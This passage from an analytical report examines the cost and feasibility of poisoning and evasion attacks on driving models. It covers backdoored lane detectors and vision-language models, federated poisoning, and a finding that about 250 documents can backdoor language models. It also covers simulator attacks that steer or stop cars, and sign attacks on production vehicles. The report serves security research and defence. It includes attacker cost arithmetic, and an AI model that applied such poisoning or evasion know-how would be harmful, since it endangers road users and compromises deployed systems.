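| Han and colleagues | Lane detectors | 20 to 100 images (0.55% to 2.8%) | Direction wrong by 15.8° to 26.3° on average | Traffic cones |
| Liao and colleagues | Lane detectors | About 360 or 8,800 images (10%) | 67% to 95% in digital tests, 57% in photographs | Cones or a patch of mud |
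| Chen and colleagues | End-to-end driving in simulation | 10% of drives, plus near-miss examples | 56% to 100% of trips failed | Two coordinated cars |
| Liu and colleagues | Vision-language model | 5% to 20% of images | About 3% to 71% for bicycle reflections | A suitable reflection |
| Wang and colleagues | Vision-language models | 2.5% to 10% of examples | 75% to 100% | Graffiti and control of the question's language |
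| Shuai and colleagues | Video world model and planner | 853 or 1,707 clips in each pass through the data (2.5% or 5%) | 70.0% or 86.2% | A rider in particular clothes |

### Federated learning

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server, which averages them. Tesla and Rivian instead collect the recordings centrally.

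To poison federated learning, an attacker needs control of participating cars, or of software that can pass for them, rather than access to a dataset. The developer never sees the cars' recordings, so it cannot inspect them. If the server takes a plain average of updates from 1,000 cars, each car has a weight of only 0.1%, but an attacker with one car can compensate by sending an exaggerated update. If the server limits the size of each update, the attacker has to control more cars. Updates from uncompromised cars may also gradually remove the backdoor, so the attacker may have to take part in many rounds of training.

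The cost therefore depends on what share of the cars the attacker controls and how long those cars stay connected. The shares of poisoned images in the table are not a substitute for either figure.

### An attack on trust scores

Some attacks are called poisoning but do not alter training data. Cars that share sensor data may give one another trust scores and lower the score of any car whose data conflicts with the majority. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker places an object that LiDAR detects from some directions and misses from others. When one honest car misses the object and the others report it, the system lowers that car's trust score.

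The defences wrongly flagged or suppressed the chosen car in up to 87.76% of scenarios. Losing its data lowered the average precision of the shared perception by up to 6.0 percentage points. Under the definitions used here, this is a physical evasion attack because it leaves the trained models unchanged. The attacker doesn't need access to a dataset, but needs full knowledge of the perception model and the defence to design the object, and must then place it correctly among moving cars. A countermeasure that leaves disputed areas out of the trust calculation cut the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%.

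### The price of getting data in

The best-known estimate of what poisoning costs comes from research on datasets of web pages. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses have lapsed, and anyone who buys one can choose the image that later developers receive.

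"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, at roughly $1.50 per thousand, or 70,000 in COYO-700M, at roughly $0.86 per thousand. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets studied. The captions stay fixed, so swapping a picture produces a wrongly labelled example. The $60 covers the domain names but not the work of finding them and preparing the pictures. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on such a dataset.

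None of the ten is a driving dataset. The makers of KITTI and nuScenes store and distribute the recordings themselves, so an attacker who takes over a lapsed web address gains no control over them. The $60 attack could affect cars indirectly, because some driving models contain parts that other developers trained on web images, such as the image model in DriveVLM. A backdoor would have to survive the later training on driving data, and none of these vehicle studies tested that from start to finish.

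For driving data, Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both imagine the attacker as a dishonest annotation company. Chen and colleagues show that this is realistic, since the makers of nuScenes and PandaSet credit Scale AI with labelling, and BDD100K relied on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. But an annotator normally returns only labels, for pictures the developer already has. Most of the attacks in the table also require altered pictures, and the attack on end-to-end driving changes recorded actions, which come from the car's own log. A developer who keeps the originals would not train on the altered versions. The attacker in these experiments therefore resembles a supplier of complete datasets more than a labeller.

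An attacker could also stage a scene in front of a fleet car's cameras. This gets a picture into the data without inside access, but honest annotators would label it correctly. To get it mislabelled, the attacker would also need access to the labelling process.

### Share and absolute number

Vehicle researchers usually report the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. In a German case study on road signs, that share went as high as half. The number of poisoned items matters more for the attacker's budget, because each one takes some work to make and insert.

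Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether success in language models depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and increased the text in proportion to model size, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

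The same 250 poisoned items make up 0.25% of a dataset of 100,000 and 0.025% of a dataset of a million. If an attack's success depends on the share of items that are poisoned, a developer becomes safer by collecting more data. If it depends on the number of poisoned items, the extra data doesn't give this protection and may give the attacker more opportunities to insert them. If each poisoned clip cost $5 to make and insert (an invented figure), 250 clips would cost $1,250 whatever the size of the dataset, while the cost of poisoning 1% of the clips would grow with the dataset.

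| Clips in the training set | 250 clips as a share | Clips in a 1% share | Cost of a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 100,000 | $500,000 |

None of the vehicle studies here ran this test on a driving model. Han and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images but kept one dataset, so the poisoned share rose with the number. The same is true of the studies by Wang and colleagues and Shuai and colleagues. Liao and colleagues used datasets of different sizes and poisoned 10% of each. The attack worked less well on CULane, even though it had about 24 times as many poisoned images. But CULane has more complicated scenes, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of content. A proper test would add the same few hundred poisoned clips to progressively larger samples of similar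 driving.

The figure of 250 may not carry over to driving models, for which the number could be well below or well above that. A trigger phrase is identical every time, whereas a traffic cone's appearance changes with distance, angle and light. Developers also train driving models on the same data repeatedly. Over 20 passes with 853 poisoned clips in each, Shuai and colleagues' model would process poisoned clips about 17,000 times. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of training steps that include poison is what matters. If so, a count of distinct files understates the model's exposure. On the other hand, 20 images were enough to mislead a lane detector.

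### Coming back with the trigger

Even after the developer releases the trained model, the attacker may not know whether the backdoor works until they test it on a car that runs the new software. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so a later update could remove it without the attacker knowing.

Each use of the trigger adds to the attacker's cost. Cones are cheap and one person can put them out, while two coordinated cars need two drivers and the right traffic. Since one trigger should work on every car with the poisoned model, poisoning tends to have a high development cost and a low cost per use. It makes most sense for an attacker who wants to affect many cars or choose when the attack happens.

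### Provenance and filtering

Records of where data came from make it harder for an attacker to gain access. Carlini and colleagues recommend that makers of web datasets publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does. An attacker who buys a lapsed web address then can't swap the picture unnoticed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check. It also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing, and it can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the maker listed it.

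A developer can record which car or supplier each clip of fleet data came from and limit how many clips it accepts from each. With a limit of 25, an attacker who needs 250 clips has to control ten sources. A developer that finds one poisoned clip can also throw out everything else from the same source.

If a filter catches a share d of poisoned items, the attacker must supply m / (1 − d) to get m of them through. To get 250 past a filter that catches 90%, the attacker must supply 2,500. Existing filters seem much weaker against carefully made poisoned items. Liao and colleagues tried three detectors of artificial images on their poisoned pictures, and the best caught less than 3%. At that rate, the attacker would need to supply at most 258.

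Even so, a 3% detection rate would flag seven or eight of the 250, and one might be enough to start an investigation. But false alarms make this difficult. Liao and colleagues report that the detectors correctly classified more than 90% of clean images, which still allows up to 100,000 false alarms per million clean images. The detectors also look for signs of artificial editing, which a genuine recording of a staged scene would not contain. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, detected 6% of the pictures with cones and 3% of those with mud, though newer models may well do better.

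Cleaning the model after training was no more effective. When Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 passes, the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. Removing most of the neurons in one layer lowered the success rate to 16%, but it also lowered the detector's accuracy on clean images from 74% to 21%.

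## Whole-system tests in simulation

Because the rest of a driving system may correct a perception error, researchers have to attack a complete system to find out how often fooling a model leads to unsafe driving, but few have done so. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) read 50 candidate papers for *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* and found only 21 with attacks on learned components that made a vehicle violate a safety or functional requirement. Some of the others tested a model on recorded data, or reported its errors without saying what the vehicle did.

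Most of the 21 studies used simulators, which are cheaper and faster than road tests and endanger nobody. The typical attacker in these studies knows everything about the model but little about the rest of the system.

### How closed-loop testing works

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, distinguish open-loop from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, researchers feed recorded sensor data to the driving system and compare its planned path with what an expert driver did. An error in the planned path has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the simulator generates the car's sensor data, and the driving system returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator then moves the car and generates the next scene from its new position. Sahu and colleagues ran this cycle 20 times per simulated second.

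The loop can correct an error or make it worse. A car that drifts left sees the lane from a new angle, and the model may steer back. But if the new view is unlike the training data, the model may make a larger error.

Object tracking filters out short detection errors because a tracker starts to follow an object only after several detections in a row and drops it only after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested trackers with different limits, including 5 and 40 misses. If an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of missing the sign in all of 5 given consecutive frames is 59%, compared with 1.5% for 40 frames.

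### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with three attack designs and filmed them as a driver would approach them, from 45 metres away to 4. They measured how often four object detectors found the sign at each distance. In the simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, and the software randomly dropped detections at the measured rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from openpilot.

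The attacks hid the sign from the detectors in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, depending on the attack and the detector. The car never ran the sign in ten trials of each combination.

The reason is that the attacks worked best on distant signs, which the car does not yet need to detect. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs v² / (2a) to stop, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph and 6 m/s², so it only has to detect the sign before it is that close. One attack had an overall success rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

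The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an unweighted average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. Averaging the published results for the unaltered sign in the same way gives a miss rate of about 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking, and the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average. Against the YOLO v5 detector, one attack's success rate at fooling the detector rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while the rate at which the car ran the sign at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. The second rate rose much more because the tracker and the braking distance act as thresholds. Fooling the detector more often may not affect the car's behavior until it is enough to make the tracker drop the sign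 in time.

The original attacks still caused traffic violations or collisions in some settings. When the car braked at only 3.4 m/s², it needed 36 metres to stop from 35 mph instead of about 20. With this weaker braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 made the car drive past the stop sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a pattern on a T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned version did so in about 82%.

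Ten runs without a violation are also weak evidence that an attack never works. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true violation rate could be as high as 26%. Dropping detections at random may also understate the attack's effect. Successive frames look alike, so real misses probably occur in many frames in a row, and a tracker drops an object only after many consecutive misses.

### Rules that overrule the model

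Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving systems, called agents, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that uses the CARLA driving simulator. They did not change the agents' code. Their attacker knows the camera model's parameters but nothing about the other modules, and adds one fixed printed pattern to the scene.

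Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails). TCP stopped in each of three repeated trials, but kept driving when the researchers used random noise instead.

Patterns meant to steer the car into the opposite lane or past a turn failed against TCP and NEAT, even though they changed the path the model predicted. Both agents compare the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. The car stayed in its lane even when Wong and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with a constant left turn. When they switched off TCP's rule, the attack succeeded. NEAT took the turn correctly even without its rule, probably because of the controller that converts the path into steering commands. The researchers calculated that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations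 in the simulated town.

The GPS rule checks direction but not speed, which may be why stopping the car was easier than steering it. To steer the car, an attacker needs to know about more of the system, which adds to the cost. However, the results come from only two locations, and the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the pattern because simulated daylight bleached its colours. The successful attacks therefore avoided a problem that a printed pattern would have outdoors.

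### Leading a car to another destination

In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wants the car to drive normally to the wrong place. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the vehicle, watches how the victim responds, and switches between images prepared in advance, each designed to produce a different amount of steering. This is a closed loop of its own, since the attacker can correct for an image that had too little effect.

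The researchers tested 39 routes in CARLA with two agents, TCP and the vision-language-action model SimLingo. They counted an attack as successful if the car came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit. The attack succeeded on 34 of the 39 routes (87%) with each agent. With SimLingo, it succeeded on 12 of 13 routes with one junction and 10 of 13 with three, since each junction gives the car another chance to return to its own route.

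In most of these tests, the attacker has the victim's model or one that behaves like it, but does not see the victim's live outputs or planned route. Images made for one version of TCP also worked on two others, which followed 79% to 100% of the attacker's route across four test routes. On one route tested under 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack failed to keep control in three because of heavy rain or glare.

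A defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced the attack's successes from 13 of 14 routes to 9. But in four of the five failed attacks, the car had already completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route, so the defence would have done little to protect a passenger.

Sun and colleagues also tried the images on a small model car indoors. When the car was set to drive straight, an image meant to turn it left made it steer 20.5° to the left on average. The images can therefore work through a real camera, but the model car did not have to pass junctions or follow its own route.

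### Disturbed cameras and a detector for them

Sahu and colleagues assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the driving system. They imitated three disturbances by editing the camera images: blur caused by sound, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and false objects added digitally. They tested two CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic. Both agents also use LiDAR, which the researchers left undisturbed.

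The result is a driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

Transfuser scored 100 without an attack and 0.13 with blur in every frame, after it had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Blur in every eleventh frame, or about twice a second, still caused two collisions. Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its commands, and its score generally fell less under attack. Even without an attack, though, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time and scored 74.24.

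Many of the other results are irregular. Interfuser scored 100 in several attacked runs, which is higher than its score in the undisturbed run, and stronger interference sometimes did less harm than weaker. Judging by the violation counts, Sahu and colleagues appear to have run each setting once, and they acknowledge that the simulator has some randomness. The effect of continuous blur is large enough to be convincing despite this, but the small differences between settings are not.

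They also built a detector that checks whether overlapping camera views agree with each other and with the previous frame. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. However, they had trained it on the same three kinds of disturbance used in the test, and the attackers did not know about it. The 1,780 undisturbed samples produced no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence. At 20 checks a second, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms an hour, too many for a car to drive normally if it made a safe stop at each one.

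### Why the results differ

| Study | Driving system | Attack | Knowledge assumed | Measure of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Detector with tracker, planner and controller | Altered stop sign | Full for the detector | Running the sign | 0% with original attacks, about 70% after redesign |
| Wong and colleagues | TCP, NEAT and Rails | Fixed printed pattern | Full for the camera model, none for other modules | Stopping or leaving the route | All three stopped; steering failed against TCP and NEAT |
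| Sun and colleagues | SimLingo and TCP | Changing images on a vehicle ahead | Usually full for the model, none for the planned route | Reaching the attacker's destination | 34 of 39 routes for each agent |
| Sahu and colleagues | Transfuser and Interfuser | Disturbed camera images | None | Driving score | Score cut by up to 99% |

Wong and colleagues tried to push the car out of its lane or past a turn with a fixed pattern, but TCP resisted. Sun and colleagues managed to steer it along ordinary roads with images that they kept adjusting. Neither group tested the other's attack, so it is unclear which difference between the attacks matters most.

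Changing the measure of harm can reverse the ranking of attacks. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on SimLingo over ten simulated routes. An attack that alters colours reduced route completion to 0%, but the car stood still and hit nothing. The simplest attack let the car complete 42% of the route, more than under any other attack, but caused the most collisions, an average of 2.7. An attacker who wants to block traffic would therefore choose a different method from one who wants a crash.

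### The cost of each success

An attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. If F is the one-off cost of developing the attack, c the cost of each attempt, n the number of attempts and p the probability that an attempt succeeds, then

expected cost per success = (F + n × c) / (n × p)

The attacker's cost per success is the total cost divided by the expected number of successes. In an invented example, the attacker pays a fixed cost F of $1,000 plus c = $50 for each of n = 20 attempts, or $2,000 in total. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.9, the attacker can expect 18 successes at about $111 each. At p = 0.1, the attacker can expect two at $1,000 each.

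The value of p has to be the chance of the effect the attacker wants, which here is a car running the stop sign. If an analyst used the detector's 71.2% miss rate instead, each success would seem to cost about $140 at the invented prices. If the true chance is no more than 26%, the upper limit from ten runs without a violation, each success costs at least $385, and if it is zero, no amount of spending will produce one.

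A low p keeps the cost per success high however many attempts the attacker makes. As n grows, the cost per success approaches c / p, which is about $56 at p = 0.9 and $500 at p = 0.1. Spending more on development to raise p can therefore lower the cost per success. For 20 attempts, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 does so as long as the total development cost stays below $17,000. The redesign by Wang and colleagues was an improvement of this kind, but they did not report how much work it took.

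The cost of an attempt also depends on the type of attack. Each car that passes an altered sign is another attempt at almost no extra cost. If 1,000 cars pass in a day and p is only 1%, about ten will run the sign, unless someone removes it first. Leading a car to another destination requires a vehicle, a screen and usually a driver for every trip, so a high p matters much more for that attack.

### What simulators leave out

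A simulation can help to estimate p but is little help in estimating c, because simulated attackers do not have to buy equipment, reach the site or avoid witnesses. It can also leave out the time needed to compute an attack. Zeng and colleagues needed about 6.7 seconds on a powerful graphics card to generate each altered image, but inserted one every ten frames, which is one every half second at 20 frames a second. A simulator can pause while each image is generated, but an attacker would have to keep up with a moving car. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing images in advance or inserting only a few at critical moments.

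Simulated images also differ from what a real camera records. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by using detection rates from real video, but their car still drove in a simulator. More realistic platforms exist, but Wong and colleagues point out that researchers who use them have to build their own driving system and scenarios, which makes it harder to compare many agents.

Some simulation errors make attacks look harder than they are. Sun and colleagues attribute some of their failed attacks to crashes of the simulation software, which would not protect a real car. CARLA and many of its agents are free, so an attacker can also use simulation to develop and test a pattern privately before spending anything on a road trial. This saves less if the target is a production vehicle whose software the attacker cannot run.

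## Tests on commercial vehicles and records of real attacks

Researchers who attack a production car usually cannot inspect its software, and they may have to drive past a sign for each query. Only a few teams have done this work, mostly on driver-assistance systems that leave a human in charge. Reports of malicious attacks on driving models are even rarer, although people often block or damage robotaxis by simpler means.

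### Early tests on Teslas and Mobileye cameras

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road led a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, the company also acknowledged that the work had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill". The research abstract in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* mentions root access to the Autopilot computer, which means full control of its software. The price of the stickers therefore doesn't reflect what it took to develop the attack.

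A few months later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The researchers had designed the signs without access to the model.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) presents 18 months of work by the security company. The team tested a Tesla Model S and a Model X from 2016, both with a Mobileye camera that reads speed-limit signs. Stickers designed to fool the team's own classifier also fooled the camera. The team then removed stickers until a single small piece of tape was enough to make the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The car began to accelerate, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The car accelerated only with an early version of the cruise control, and only when the driver switched it on in a particular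 way.

Tesla and Mobileye thanked McAfee but announced no plans to fix the older system. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the taped sign in limited tests. Mobileye responded publicly that human drivers make such mistakes too, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). Nearly all of the 18 months counts as development time, so a second attacker who found the same kind of car would need only the tape.

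In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla Model X brake for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. They also stopped it with a stop sign shown for about half a second in a video advertisement. A Mobileye 630, which only warns the driver, gave false notifications. The researchers estimate that the equipment costs a few hundred dollars and say that the attack takes no special expertise and leaves no evidence at the scene.

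Those are the inventors' own estimates. Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* adds that the projections worked at night, that the advertisement ran on a television-sized screen beside a small road, and that the team had experimented for two years. Using a real billboard would also require hacking its computer, which takes some skill.

Tesla again replied that Autopilot requires an attentive driver. In Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, Mobileye's executives deny any flaw, arguing that the device detected a picture of a sign and accepted it. Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, argued that a car with LiDAR would have resisted the attack. His argument is convincing for the pedestrian, because LiDAR would detect no body on the road, but less so for a sign, because LiDAR cannot read what a surface displays. Nassi's team did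 not test a car with LiDAR, but he warned that a car that ignores anything detected by only one sensor will probably have some accidents.

### Published attacks on four production cars

Each of these teams attacked one or two systems with its own method, so their results are weak evidence about other cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't reveal which four they tested, to protect the makers.

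All three attacks keep the car from detecting a sign, and each had worked on models other than the one used to design it. One was a sticker method by Eykholt and colleagues. Nobody had published the code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors. On research models, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals and the third performed better. An attacker who started from the published papers would have to do the same work, but the study does not report how many hours it took.

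The researchers optimised each attack against two public detectors, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. They drove the cars at 5 mph towards stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They tested each combination three times. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

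| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Keeps a sign in memory for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. The laboratory results also did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car but hid no sign from any of these four. One of the two patterns from the attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, fooled C2 in every run.

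Three runs are too few to rule out any single attack, because a pattern that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The low speed also gave the cars more time to detect each sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so a pattern that failed on the roof might work better on a road. The researchers also checked only the car's display, not its driving.

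Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts every model from all five candidate brands. If the untested car was the Toyota, the share falls to about 19%.

The study also gives a rare indication of how long queries take on a real car. Testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per vehicle, or about three minutes per pass. At that pace, the 1,000 queries that NIST gives as a usual upper limit for recent methods would take about 50 hours. The attacker would also have to buy or hire the car.

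### How memory changes the attack

To investigate why the success rate was low, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it, whereas object trackers in research systems usually drop an object within three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If an attack succeeds with probability x at each of m opportunities, and the opportunities are independent, then

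chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

The number of opportunities, m, is d / (v × t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. If x is 50% and there are five opportunities, the attacker has a 3.1% chance of hiding a sign and a 96.9% chance of making one appear. The usual measure, which averages over video frames, gives 50% for both.

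Wang and colleagues reassessed the published attacks on research models, using a version of these formulas in which x varies with distance. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the three hiding attacks had average success rates of 47.5% to 87.1% by the usual measure, but 5.2% to 45.1% once the calculation included memory. When the attacker had no knowledge of the model, including memory lowered the average from 39.1% to 12.6%. One of the three original papers also contains an attack that creates false signs, and that attack's success rate without knowledge of the model was 64.2%.

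The choice of measure affects how much an attacker should spend on development. One refinement makes false signs work at both long and short range. It raised the success rate by 22 percentage points on the usual measure, but only from 98.2% to 100% when memory was included, so an attacker would gain almost nothing from the extra design work.

The formulas probably overstate how hard it is to hide a sign, because an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. They are also sensitive to t, and the tests showed only that t is one second or less. For a car at 30 mph that can detect a sign from 30 metres, an attack with x at 90% has a 79% chance of hiding the sign if t is one second and about a 1% chance if t is a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over the whole range of possible values of t.

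Memory does not explain every failed attack on the car park roof either. None of the six patterns fooled C1, which does not keep signs in memory, and the only car that any pattern fooled does keep them.

### False signs and printed commands

A later test fits the prediction that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a car's system recognizes as a stop or speed-limit sign. They report 97% success against the sign recognition of two leading car brands, although they designed the patterns on research models without access to the cars' software. They cleared the car's memory between runs so that one success could not count twice. Two of the researchers also worked on the study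 of four cars, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

The industry has also responded to the printed commands that Burbano and colleagues tested on a small robotic car. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), Mobileye says such signs would be a concern only if a car relied on a single vision-language-action model for everything. Its own system combines several models with fixed safety rules, and gives less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored. A source at a self-driving company added that no production car yet relies on a vision-language model alone. Both have an interest in reassuring the public, and neither cites a test. The researchers in these studies did not try their attacks on a working robotaxi, so the industry's confidence in those vehicles rests mainly on their design.

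### The search for malicious attacks

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Some of the database's reports are not about malicious use. One, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), is a copy of Keen Lab's own announcement.

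Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of autonomous vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this total does not show whether anyone had tampered with a sign or a sensor. Tesla stated in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of Keen Lab's research, but a car maker can only rule out attacks that it would recognise in its data.

None of these sources contains a confirmed case of someone maliciously using evasion or poisoning against a driving model. The nearest case involves surveillance cameras. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was* (2026) reports that a patterned wrap prevented a model deployed in commercial roadside cameras from recognising a car.

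### Cones, eggs and slashed tyres

People have used simple methods to interfere with robotaxis. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs* describes a man in Denver who allegedly blocked Waymo's cars with his own, surrounded them with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Waymo counted at least 30 incidents after it began service there in September 2026. It estimated cleaning costs at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, but Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* puts the total so far at about $2,000. Prosecutors declined to bring charges because they saw no damage, but later began collecting evidence of it.

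In San Francisco, activists have stopped robotaxis by putting a cone on the car. According to Cuthbertson, the software treats the cone as a sign of road works that the car must not pass. This is close to an attack on the driving system because it exploits a known response, but a perception model that detects the cone is correct, since the cone is real. The car stops because a cautious rule does not fit the situation. Perception errors and unsuitable rules would be harder to tell apart in a car driven by an end-to-end model, which may have no separate rule.

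A person can have the same effect by standing close to the car. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes how a man kept a Waymo with three passengers from moving for six minutes while he punched its windows. The car drove off once he had moved far enough away. Its perception was correct throughout, and the man could keep it in place because it would not drive near a person.

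Other cases are plain vandalism. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) reports two lawsuits by Waymo. In one, the company accuses a woman of slashing tyres on 19 cars, at a cost of nearly $22,000, and in the other, a man of deliberately driving into a Waymo and causing $46,000 in damage. International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic* describes the July 2026 arrest of a man who had climbed onto a Waymo in Los Angeles and torn parts off it.

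All these people needed little or no money, skill or knowledge of the software. Their main risk was being identified, since a robotaxi's cameras record whoever approaches it. The Denver case suggests that being identified can have few consequences when prosecutors see no crime.

### How phishers evade a detector

Fraudulent web pages provide better evidence about how real attackers evade a model, because security companies collect them in large numbers. In the phishing study that NIST cites, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector's records for July 2022, focusing on the 40 websites that fraudsters most often imitated. The detector combines several image classifiers and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. It had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain.

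Two of the researchers inspected about half of these pages and stopped once they had found 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The pages they rejected were simply unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. Of those 100 possible evasions, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left out the company's name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to confuse software that reads text in images.

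Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that these attackers probably did not calculate gradients, but concede that only the attackers could confirm this. The sample also contains only pages on which the detector had low confidence, so it would exclude any gradient-based attack that caused a high-confidence error.

Phishers are an imperfect guide to people who might attack cars. They earn money from each success and can try many web pages at little risk, so they have good reason to look for the easiest method that works. Someone who wants to cause one crash may be willing to put far more money and effort into a single attempt.

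### Two explanations for a thin record

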